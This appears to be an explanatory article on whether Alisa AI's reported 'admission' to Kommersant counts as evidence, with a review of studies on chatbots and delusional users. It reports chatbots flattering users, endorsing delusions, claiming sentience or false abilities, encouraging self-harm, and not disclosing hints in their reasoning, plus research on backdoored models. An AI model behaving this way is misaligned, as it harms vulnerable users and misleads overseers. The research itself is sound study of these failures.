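The psychotherapist Mikhail Otvetchikov told the Moskva news agency that some models had echoed the unhealthy beliefs of users with mental disorders, with undesirable consequences. He also worried that a healthy person who prefers a chatbot to human company and constantly seeks its approval might mistake its imitation of empathy for the real thing and become unhealthily attached to it. He did not suggest that this person would become psychotic.

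RuNews24 ran the most alarming headline, *«ИИ до психушки доведёт»* (2026), roughly "AI will drive you to the madhouse", and stated that chatbots provoke schizophrenia and paranoia. Andrei Zberovsky, the psychologist it cites, made a narrower claim, that constant communication with AI can provoke latent disorders, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. A person with a latent disorder looks healthy until it appears, so Zberovsky and Suleymanov could agree about the same patient, even though Zberovsky's comments led to a frightening headline and Suleymanov's were reassuring.

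In an earlier article on the same site, *«Дофаминовая ловушка»* (2026) ("The dopamine trap"), the clinical psychologist Olesya Inevskaya warned that chatbots' readiness to agree, together with their lack of professional context, could increase anxiety and encourage morbid fantasies. She was talking about people who discuss their emotional troubles with a chatbot, whereas Suleymanov saw its agreeableness as a danger to psychiatric patients with delusions.

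Nechaev recommended seeing a doctor about growing suspicion, a conviction of being persecuted, serious sleep problems or marked changes in behaviour. A person with these signs needs help whether or not the chatbot caused them.

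## What did Alisa AI say about itself, and does it count as evidence?

Alisa AI told Kommersant that it has no mechanism to stop it playing along with delusional users, but this is very weak evidence about how Yandex built the assistant. A chatbot can't look up which safeguards its developers have installed, and a leading question can easily get it to describe a fault it doesn't have. The statement may still be true, but only Yandex could have confirmed it.

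### What exactly did Kommersant report?

Kommersant paraphrased Alisa AI in both the main article and the news item without giving the question, and no transcript of the exchange has appeared elsewhere.

The wording of the journalist's question can strongly affect the answer. "Is it true that nothing stops you from playing along?" leads the chatbot toward a yes, while "What do you do when a user seems delusional?" leaves the answer open. It would also help to know whether the journalist had told Alisa AI about the Vanderbilt study earlier in the conversation, because a chatbot's answer depends on everything said before it.

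The paraphrase is also ambiguous. The Russian verb Kommersant used (заставил бы) means "would force" or "would make". The paraphrase could mean that Alisa AI has no safeguard at all, which would be a serious failing in a product for the general public. It could also mean that nothing guarantees Alisa AI will respond well, which is true of nearly every chatbot, since training makes some replies more likely but doesn't rule the others out. Most readers would probably assume the more alarming meaning.

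### What is Alisa AI?

Yandex launched Alisa in 2017 as a voice assistant similar to Apple's Siri. In May 2023 Yandex added a large language model, which users switched on by saying "Alice, let's get creative!", and warned that the assistant might occasionally make factual errors. A year later Yandex moved the whole assistant to a newer model, YandexGPT 3. Yandex announced the present product, Alice AI, on 28 October 2025 in *Alice, what's new?* (2025) and promised that it would also carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant table.

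Alisa AI had 41 million weekly users in early September 2026, five times as many as a year before, according to figures from Yandex's press service published by the technology site iXBT.com. If OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT applied to them, about 29,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania while using Alisa AI. The real number could be quite different, because the two services have different users. Education accounted for 14% of Alisa AI's requests that month, for instance, so many of its users were probably schoolchildren and students.

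It is not entirely clear which model answered Kommersant. Yandex's engineers write in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from November, that they built the October 2025 model on Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on several trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly to improve its Russian. Yandex updated the models behind the chat in June 2026. In September it released another model, trained from scratch, which CNews, a Russian technology news site, described as experimental. The answer Kommersant received in October therefore probably came from the June version.

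The June update also made Alisa AI more personal. According to CNews, it now adapts to the user's style, remembers facts from earlier conversations and switches to the informal "ты" when this seems appropriate. Yandex had added AI characters with their own personalities a week earlier, and in July it was inviting people to use voice chat to talk over their plans or get things off their chest. Many people will enjoy these features, but if a man tells Alisa AI that his neighbours are watching him, it may remember this in later conversations. Because Yandex encourages people to confide in its chatbot, it has more reason to explain what happens when they confide a delusion.

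Yandex does not seem to have explained this publicly. Its *AI / ML Security* page lists rewards for outside researchers who find weaknesses, including $2,000 to $11,000 for ways of corrupting a model's training data, but the programme concerns attacks on the system. Yandex's engineers also test their models' medical knowledge, and the new model scored 63.6% on their questions. A model could answer every such question correctly, including one on the definition of a delusion, and still agree with a delusional user.

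### How does a chatbot answer a question about itself?

Researchers call a model's statements about its own workings or behaviour self-reports. The term can be misleading, because a person reports a headache based on feeling it, and it is much less clear what a chatbot's statements about itself are based on.

When someone sends a message, the company's software usually combines it with the earlier conversation and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user can't see. The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. Life.ru published a similar explanation for lay readers in December 2026, in which the IT expert Sergei Polinenko said that a chatbot picks the most probable continuation based on the wording of the question and the previous messages, and does not check each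 statement against sources.

The model answers a question about safeguards by the same process. It can use its system prompt, if the prompt says anything relevant, and otherwise relies on what it learned in training. It doesn't read Yandex's code or a list of the programs running alongside it. Its training data includes many articles about chatbots that flatter their users, so it could easily restate a general claim about chatbots in the first person.

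Models make much simpler mistakes about themselves for the same reason. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, presumably because its training data contained so much ChatGPT output. If a model can get its own name wrong, its description of its safeguards is poor evidence of how they work. Alisa AI's starting point was a Chinese model, so what it generates about itself may partly come from text about other products.

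The training data also ends before the model is released. If Yandex added a safeguard after the data ends, Alisa AI would have no information about it unless it appeared in the system prompt or a web search.

A single answer may not be typical. SAN's *‘Alice,’ Russia’s AI, says ‘better keep quiet’ on Putin, political questions* describes how Thomas Kent, who teaches at Columbia University, asked the assistant political questions. When he asked whether Putin was a dictator, it first answered "I'd better keep quiet". When he repeated the question, it reportedly answered that Putin had been openly trying to intimidate the opposition. If Kommersant had asked its question in ten new conversations, it might have got several different answers, and counting how often each one came up would have been more informative than any single answer.

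### Could the confession itself be sycophancy?

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, including journalists. If the journalist's question implied that Alisa AI lacked a safeguard, agreeing would have been the sycophantic reply.

False confessions of this kind are well documented. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In one experiment, after the assistant had answered a factual question, they told it that they didn't think the answer was right and asked whether it was sure. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Claude 1.3 is a very old model and newer ones are less likely to give in like this, but the experiment shows why an admission from a chatbot needs checking.

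If Alisa AI confessed only because it was asked a leading question, the confession wouldn't be evidence about Yandex's safeguards, but it would be a small example of the agreeableness that psychiatrists worry about. Kommersant would then have been roughly right to be concerned, though for the wrong reason. Even so, a chatbot that accepts a journalist's plausible suggestion about software might still refuse to tell a frightened man that his neighbours really are spying on him.

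Kommersant could have checked for this by asking the opposite question in a new conversation: "Is it true that you have a reliable mechanism to stop you playing along with delusions?" If Alisa AI had said yes to that too, the two answers would have been worth printing only as an example of how easily it agrees.

Alisa AI's confession that it has no safeguard is evidence only to the extent that the confession would be more likely if it were true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alisa AI would confess 80% of the time if it had no safeguard and 60% of the time if it had one. Someone who thought beforehand that the chance of there being no safeguard was 50% should then raise this to 57%. Kommersant put the claim in its summary, but on these numbers the confession is very weak evidence for it.

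### Can language models describe themselves accurately?

In some experiments, chatbots have correctly described their own behaviour, including behaviour that nobody had told them about.

The best example for Alisa AI's case is *Tell me about yourself* (2025) by Betley, Bao and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o further on examples of a particular habit, such as always choosing the riskier of two economic options. The examples never named the habit. When they asked the model about itself, it described itself as inclined to take risks. Another version, trained to write code with security holes, described its code as insecure.

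By analogy, a chatbot that training had made too agreeable might correctly report that it tends to agree too much. If Alisa AI had told Kommersant, "I often play along with users", this research would be a reason to take the answer somewhat seriously. But although the models in the experiment could describe their own tendencies, the experiment didn't test whether they knew about mechanisms, such as any monitoring programs their developers had installed.

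Betley and colleagues came closer to Kommersant's question in a further experiment, where they gave some models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the user's message contains a certain trigger. The models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, but by default they could not state what the trigger was. So a model may have patchy information about hidden features of its own behaviour. But the backdoor was inside the model, and a filter that Yandex runs as a separate program would be outside it.

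Binder, Chua and colleagues looked for a different kind of self-knowledge in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, then compared each model's predictions with those of a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. Meta's Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. This suggests that Llama had information about itself that GPT-4o lacked, but Llama was still wrong more than half the time, and the advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks.

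Others found no such advantage. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald asked 21 open models which sentences were grammatical, and compared each model's answers with the probabilities it gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Language is basic to these models, so this result is a reason to doubt their answers to harder questions about themselves.

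Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested models' reports about their internal states more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. That is remarkable for a system that nobody trained to do it, and newer models may do better, but a newspaper would need a more reliable source.

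Models can also give a convincing explanation that is wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It used two paths at once, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one. It had apparently learned this explanation from human text, separately from the method it used.

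In another experiment, described in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions, sometimes a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A model can therefore follow someone's suggestion without reporting it, and one would want to rule that out before believing Alisa AI.

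None of these researchers asked a commercial chatbot whether it lacked a safeguard and then checked the answer with the developer. Their work gives some support for trusting a model's reports about its habits, if researchers repeat the questions and compare the answers with what the model does, but almost none for trusting a single statement about what a company has left out of its product.

### What could the missing "mechanism" be?

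"Mechanism" could refer to several things, and Alisa AI would be in a position to know about only some of them.

| Safeguard | How it works | Could the model report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers reward replies that don't confirm delusions | Perhaps as a tendency, but it has no record of its training |
| Standing instructions | The system prompt tells the model how to respond | Yes, unless it has orders to keep them secret |
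| Separate classifier | Another program scans messages and can block or replace a reply | Usually not, because the program runs outside the model |
| Referral to help | The chatbot or the app directs the user to a doctor or helpline | Only if it is in the model's training or instructions |
| Break reminders | The app interrupts a very long conversation | Usually not |

In its strong sense, Alisa AI's statement would be false if Yandex used even one of these for delusions. To establish that the statement was true, the model would need information showing that Yandex used none of them for that purpose.

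Training is the hardest to think of as a mechanism. If Yandex's staff had spent months teaching the model to respond calmly to delusional messages, the result would be spread across billions of numbers inside it, with no rule to find. A statement from the model that it has no such rule could therefore be true even if it responds well.

A model is better placed to report its standing instructions than anything else about itself, because it reads them every time. But companies often want to keep these instructions confidential. Yandex's security programme covers the disclosure of internal configuration, so a chatbot that revealed its instructions to a journalist might have a fault that Yandex would pay someone to report. If Yandex had told Alisa AI to deny having special rules, the chatbot's answer would be even less useful, but there is no evidence that Yandex did so.

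Other companies use several of these safeguards together. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reported that OpenAI was adding break reminders to ChatGPT and working with mental health professionals to help it recognize distress better. Referral is the most familiar safeguard. John Torous told Hepburn, in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, that a chatbot usually responds to a suicidal user with "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". Delusions are harder to catch this way because users seldom announce them. Darya Romancheva, a master's student at Tomsk State University, tested four Russian "psychologist" bots with complaints that included a disturbed sense of reality, and none had a safe routine for an acute crisis, www1.ru (2026) reported.

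The assistant seems to have had some way of avoiding difficult subjects. Its reply to Kent about Putin, "I'd better keep quiet", sounds like a stock phrase, and he got much the same reply to a question about propaganda. Either a filter or the model's training could produce this, and Kent was not certain whether the Russian government had any control over it. If Yandex could make its assistant cautious about Putin, it could presumably make it cautious with users who think the television is talking to them. This doesn't show that Yandex has done so, and the assistant's second answer to Kent suggests that the caution doesn't always work.

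### How does this compare with what Alisa said about Max?

According to Meduza, when Alisa told Max users in August 2026 to install other messengers, it also warned that Max sends data to servers owned by VK, a Russian internet company. It said Max collects contacts, activity times and device information, which the authorities may be able to obtain. Alisa suggested keeping Max on a separate phone, a "maxphone", without banking apps or private chats. It advised anyone who had to use Max on their main phone to open it in a browser and deny it permanent access to their location, contacts, microphone and camera.

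Alisa's claims about Max are easier to check than its claims about itself, though both may look like a chatbot revealing something its owners would rather keep quiet. Max is another company's app, and people had already written a good deal about it. Verstka's readers didn't have to trust Alisa, because outsiders can check much of what it said. A security researcher can examine whether Max uses end-to-end encryption, and anyone can read its privacy policy. Outsiders have no comparable way to check whether Yandex runs a hidden classifier.

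The Max episode also weakens one argument for believing the confession. People tend to trust a statement that harms the person making it, since few people invent faults in themselves, and courts in some countries exempt such statements from the rule against hearsay. A Yandex executive who told Kommersant that the company had no safeguard would deserve to be believed because they would be risking lawsuits and their job. Alisa has nothing to lose, and it advised users against the messenger it was running in, apparently without regard for the companies' interests. The fact that a statement from Alisa embarrasses Yandex therefore doesn't make the statement more credible.

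Yandex has explained Alisa's behaviour before. In August 2018, when Alisa was still a simpler voice assistant, users noticed its blunt answers to questions such as "Why does Putin lie?", and the opposition politician Alexei Navalny posted a video of one. Alisa had answered that question by quoting an article from the news site Krym.Realii. According to Piter.tv, Yandex's specialists told the press that the assistant "trusts too much" in what it finds online. The specialists could examine the system, so they didn't need to ask Alisa why it had answered that way.

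### What does "admitted" imply?

Kommersant wrote that Alisa AI "admitted" having no mechanism. That verb implies that the statement is true, and that Alisa AI knew this and had been reluctant to say so. If a newspaper writes that a minister "admitted" taking a bribe, readers will conclude that the minister took it and had been keeping it quiet. "Claimed" or "answered" would not imply any of this.

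In the news item's page description, Kommersant goes a little further and writes that "experts and Alisa AI" commented on the risks of AI psychosis, which presents the chatbot as a commentator alongside the psychiatrist Roman Suleymanov. Suleymanov has treated patients and can be asked to defend his opinion, whereas Alisa AI could give the opposite opinion to the next person who asks.

A more accurate sentence would have been: "Asked by Kommersant whether it had such a mechanism, Alisa AI answered that it did not; Yandex did not respond to a request for data." It would have been less striking but still usable. If Kommersant had printed the exact question and answer below it, readers could have judged how much the journalist had prompted the chatbot.

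Yandex did not reply to Kommersant. It could have confirmed which model gave the answer, what standing instructions that model has about delusions, whether a separate program checks the conversations, and how the assistant performed in any internal tests. Yandex could at least have known whether its answers were true, but it would have had an interest in making itself look good, so they would have needed checking too.

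Kommersant could also have tested Alisa AI without Yandex's help, by writing to it as a delusional user might and publishing the replies. In August 2026 Izvestia, another Russian newspaper, ran a similar test of how ChatGPT and Claude reacted to anxiety and signs of mental disorder. Researchers have done this more systematically and found large differences between models, as 404 Media reported in *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. Such tests can't reveal which mechanisms a company has installed, but they can show whether a chatbot goes along with a user's delusions, which matters more to the user.

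## How do chatbots respond to delusional users in practice?

In published tests, chatbots have often gone along with users' delusions, though some newer models do this much less than GPT-4o did. Replies also tend to get worse as a conversation gets longer. These results come from American and Chinese models, so they don't show how Alisa AI or GigaChat would respond.

Researchers can write messages that a psychotic person might send, give them to a chatbot and have people rate the replies. They can also collect and read real conversations. Both methods give better evidence than asking a chatbot about itself, because researchers see the kind of replies that a delusional user would see. A chatbot might describe itself as cautious and still agree with a man who thinks his neighbours are poisoning him.

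Researchers can send every chatbot the same invented messages, but then nobody in the conversation is ill. Studies of real users are limited to the conversations that people are willing to share.

### How did ChatGPT reply to psychotic messages?

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Psychiatry, March 2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues tested single replies from ChatGPT. They wrote 79 messages that someone with psychosis might send, covering five kinds of symptoms from a standard clinical interview: delusional ideas, suspiciousness, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised communication.

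For each of these, they wrote a control message of similar length, structure and content but without signs of psychosis. In an invented example, "My upstairs neighbours are sending rays through the ceiling, how do I shield my flat?" could be paired with "My upstairs neighbours are playing loud music, how do I soundproof my flat?" Without the controls, nobody could tell whether ChatGPT replied poorly to psychotic messages in particular or to all messages.

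On 28 and 29 August 2025, the team sent all 158 messages to GPT-5 Auto (then the default for paying users), GPT-4o (the previous paid default) and the free version available without an account. They sent each message once to each version, in a new session, and got 474 replies.

Two clinicians rated every reply as completely appropriate (0), somewhat appropriate (1) or completely inappropriate (2). When their ratings differed, Shen and colleagues averaged them and rounded down, which favored ChatGPT.

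The clinicians didn't know which version produced a reply. But they presumably had to read the message to judge the reply, so they could usually have told a psychotic message from a control. The comparison between versions is therefore better protected against bias than the comparison between psychotic and control messages.

All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. The table gives the odds ratios from the study's preprint, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that replies to psychotic and control messages were equally good.

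| Version | All versions analysed together | Each version analysed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 25.84 (12.45 to 53.66) | 43.37 (18.44 to 112.80) |
| GPT-4o | not in the abstract | 14.15 (6.12 to 37.23) |
| GPT-5 Auto | 8.53 (3.05 to 23.84) | 9.08 (4.24 to 21.02) |

Reports on the journal version give matching figures. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) gives the 43 and the nine from the separate analyses, and *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) gives the 26.

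In an exploratory analysis, grandiose and disorganised messages drew inappropriate replies more often than delusional ones. This may be because a user who announces a world-changing discovery closely resembles an ordinary enthusiastic user, whom a chatbot would normally encourage.

### What does "26 times more likely" mean?

The figure of 25.84 is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that a bad reply was 26 times as probable. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 5% of the free version's replies to control messages were less than fully appropriate. The odds would be 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 25.84 gives a probability of about 58% for psychotic messages, which is a very large increase but less than twelvefold.

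These percentages are only an illustration. According to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*, clinicians rated most control replies as completely appropriate, and a low rate of less appropriate replies makes very large odds ratios possible. The figure also counts "somewhat appropriate" replies as worse than completely appropriate ones, so "26 times more likely to respond inappropriately" further overstates the result.

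For ChatGPT in August 2025, JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* supports Roman Suleymanov's complaint that free versions are especially flawed. The odds ratio for GPT-5 Auto was about a third of the free version's (0.33, with a confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.68). The paper notes that the versions' confidence intervals overlap, but the direct comparison is the better test, and it found a difference.

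Most people use the free version. Amandeep Jutla of Columbia University, one of the researchers, told Dolan that ChatGPT had 900 million users but only 50 million subscribers. People at risk of psychosis may also be poorer than average and therefore less able to pay for the better version. But paying would not have solved the problem, because GPT-5 Auto also did far worse on psychotic messages than on controls.

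Jutla also said the team saw no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, although OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer. With only 79 psychotic messages per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

The researchers sent each message only once, and a chatbot may answer the same message differently the next time. They also tested only the first reply in a conversation. Jutla thinks this may have made ChatGPT look better than it is, because many of the reported cases of psychosis involved very long conversations.

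### What did chatbots write in real conversations?

Augustin and colleagues cite the chat logs of 19 users as evidence for an "amplification spiral". The logs come from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). They span 4,761 conversations, and one user accounts for 31% of the messages.

The researchers found these users through a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Some had already told their stories to journalists. The team left out logs that showed no signs of delusions and eight that were not in English. Because the remaining conversations had all gone wrong already, the percentages below don't measure how often this happens among all users. The researchers had no official diagnoses for most participants.

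After reading the logs, the team, which included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 codes, or labels for things a user or chatbot might write, such as a claim by the chatbot that it is conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message against the codes. To test its accuracy, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. Gemini had applied a code to 299 of these, and the human majority disagreed in 116 cases.

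The table gives the average share across users, so the user with the most messages doesn't dominate. The last column shows how often people rejected Gemini's label in the check.

| Content of the message | Average share | Labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 3 of 18 |
| Chatbot brings in mystical themes, such as awakening | 41.7% | 1 of 14 |
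| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 9 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims abilities it doesn't have | 36.7% | 9 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 3 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 1 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 4 of 12 |

The figures for grand significance and false abilities are probably much too high, because people rejected most of the labels they checked. The figure for sentience is more reliable. Gemini also missed two messages in which a chatbot endorsed a delusion, so the errors in that row partly cancel out.

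One user showed a chatbot articles and other people's accounts as evidence that it was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". It was defending the delusion after the user had begun to question it, which goes beyond simply agreeing with the user.

The researchers also confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

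The results on violence are less clear. Moore and colleagues say in one place that chatbots encouraged violence in 17% of cases and in another that they did so in a third. The 17% may be a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence. The evidence for both figures is also weak. When people checked ten messages that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence, they rejected seven of the labels, and only two users had sent five or more violent messages.

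In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Jared Moore, who led the study, told Harrison Dupré (2026) that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

### Do newer models do better in long conversations?

Of the chats where the researchers could identify the model, 81% were with GPT-4o. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of 18 users' conversations to see how newer models would have replied. They gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and collected its reply. Then they added the next messages from the original conversation, leaving out the new model's reply, and asked for another.

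OpenAI's GPT-5.1 checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. Four of these, including endorsing delusions and claiming to be sentient, formed a "delusional" category. GPT-5.1 found behaviour in this category at a rate of 86.2% in the original replies and 15.6% in GPT-5.4's.

This comparison exaggerates the progress because the researchers deliberately picked the worst parts of the original conversations. When they reran GPT-4o on the same material, its rate was only 50.3%. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure and still a big improvement, but it calls for some caution because the judge came from the same company as the model that scored 15.6%.

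Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o had a higher rate than the older GPT-4 Turbo (32.3%), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 64.1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond with the user more often (27.0%) than the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason before replying made no statistically clear difference to its rate of delusional behaviour.

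Longer conversations made several chatbot behaviours worse. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. A chatbot that passes a single-message test could therefore still fail a user who has been writing to it for weeks.

The replayed conversations contain another model's earlier replies, so a newer model might have kept the conversation from reaching that point. But the test also leaves out the memory features of real products, and those features could make replies worse. GPT-4o did worse in the original conversations than in the replays, which may be partly because the replays lacked memory or the users' standing instructions.

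In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages from a man who is stressed, isolated and sleeping badly at first, then slowly becomes psychotic and makes the AI part of his delusion. They sent one message a day to each of 15 models in November and December 2025. Four trained psychology students rated every reply, partly on whether it treated the man's experiences as possible signs of illness.

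| Model | First day it raised possible illness | Days it advised him to use chatbots less or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini 2.5 models (Flash and Pro) | never | 0 |

As the man got worse, the four models in the last row became more emotionally supportive, but they never suggested that he might be ill consistently enough for the raters to count it. This support might feel like kindness to a lonely person, and it could make him less likely to look for help elsewhere.

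GPT-5.1 eventually recognised that the user was probably ill and comforted him, but it never advised him to take a break from the chatbot that had become part of his delusion.

A chatbot can raise the alarm too early. Sterna and colleagues call Claude Haiku 4.5's response premature, because on day 3 the man had described only mild oddities. A user who is told to see a psychiatrist for being tired and suspicious may switch to a more agreeable chatbot. Each model went through the script only once, so a difference of a day or two between models could be chance.

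Much of this evidence concerns models that companies have since replaced. The real conversations were mostly with GPT-4o, and at least two newer versions of ChatGPT had come out by the time JAMA Psychiatry published the study by Shen and colleagues. The latest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in *DelusionEval* are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have since released newer ones. The old results still help explain cases from 2024 and 2025, but they are a poor guide to what a ChatGPT user would see today.

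### What can a newspaper's own test show?

Izvestia published its test of ChatGPT and Claude on 15 August 2026 in Naina Kurbanova's article "Доверяй, но проверяй" ("Trust, but verify"). The newspaper ran the test after a study warned that chatbots could amplify psychological vulnerabilities, and also asked whether AI can work with the human psyche at all.

A single example from an informal test can show that a chatbot is capable of a bad reply. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes how a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist posed as patients with various conditions. When one of them claimed to be "the next Einstein" and to have discovered "Digitospirit", ChatGPT went along with it and offered to model related cryptocurrency investments.

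Good replies are much weaker evidence. If a chatbot went along with a delusion one time in five, a journalist who sent it five messages would still get five good replies about a third of the time. A few messages are also not enough to rank ChatGPT against Claude, especially if the person judging the replies knows which chatbot wrote them.

Still, a newspaper can run such a test in an afternoon, and Izvestia's test would have been more useful to Russian readers if it had included Alisa AI.

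### How could researchers test Alisa AI and GigaChat?

The results above may not apply to Russian chatbots. The closest Russian evidence is Darya Romancheva's test of four "psychologist" bots, but those are different products.

*DelusionEval* included Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a later relative of the Alibaba model on which Yandex built the October 2025 version of Alisa AI. Qwen3.5 sometimes justified harmful replies in its written reasoning by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. In one case it reasoned that it was not scientifically sentient but was "alive" within the story through the user's love. But Yandex trained its own model much further, which may have removed this tendency or made it worse.

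A proper test would be fairly cheap. Russian-speaking psychiatrists could write 80 psychotic messages and 80 matched controls, following the design of Shen and colleagues. They should write the messages in Russian rather than translate existing ones, because delusions draw on local life, and a chatbot might reply differently to a translated message about the CIA than to one about the FSB.

The researchers would send each message to Alisa AI, GigaChat and ChatGPT in five new conversations. Including ChatGPT would help show whether a poor result came from the Russian products or from the use of Russian. This would produce 2,400 replies, which would take each clinician about 40 hours at one minute per reply.

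More repetitions would be better if the researchers could afford them, but the researchers could not count five replies to the same message as five independent pieces of evidence. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* describes a study in which each of 30 questions was put to three chatbots 100 times.

The clinicians shouldn't know which chatbot wrote a reply. Someone else would need to remove product names, typical formatting and phrases such as "I'm Alisa", then shuffle the replies. The clinicians could give each reply separate scores for recognising the psychosis, not reinforcing it, acknowledging the urgency and offering resources, which are the four parts of a good response listed by Psychiatric News Alert. The control messages would show whether a chatbot scored well only because it sent everybody to a psychiatrist.

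In addition to single messages, the researchers would need about ten scripts of 30 messages each, in two versions. The user would be distressed and delusional in one version, and equally distressed but not delusional in the other. Aquilina and colleagues' *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses a similar comparison, with 30 invented users in 16-turn conversations. Running each version three times with each chatbot would produce 180 conversations, and the clinicians could rate four replies from each, spread from beginning to end.

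A fixed script gives every chatbot the same messages, but the scripted user can't react to the replies. Another language model could play a user who does. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) used a dataset derived from 516 psychotherapy cases to develop more realistic simulated users, which they report exposed safety failures in long conversations. Simulated users would give each chatbot a slightly different conversation, so it would make sense to use fixed scripts for the main comparison and simulated users as a check.

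The researchers should test the apps that people use, because a filter that runs outside the model might not be active when they contact the model directly. They should turn memory off for the single messages and on for some of the long conversations, since Alisa AI can remember what users have told it. They would also have to record the date and, where possible, the model version, because a test from May could have been out of date after Yandex's June 2026 update.
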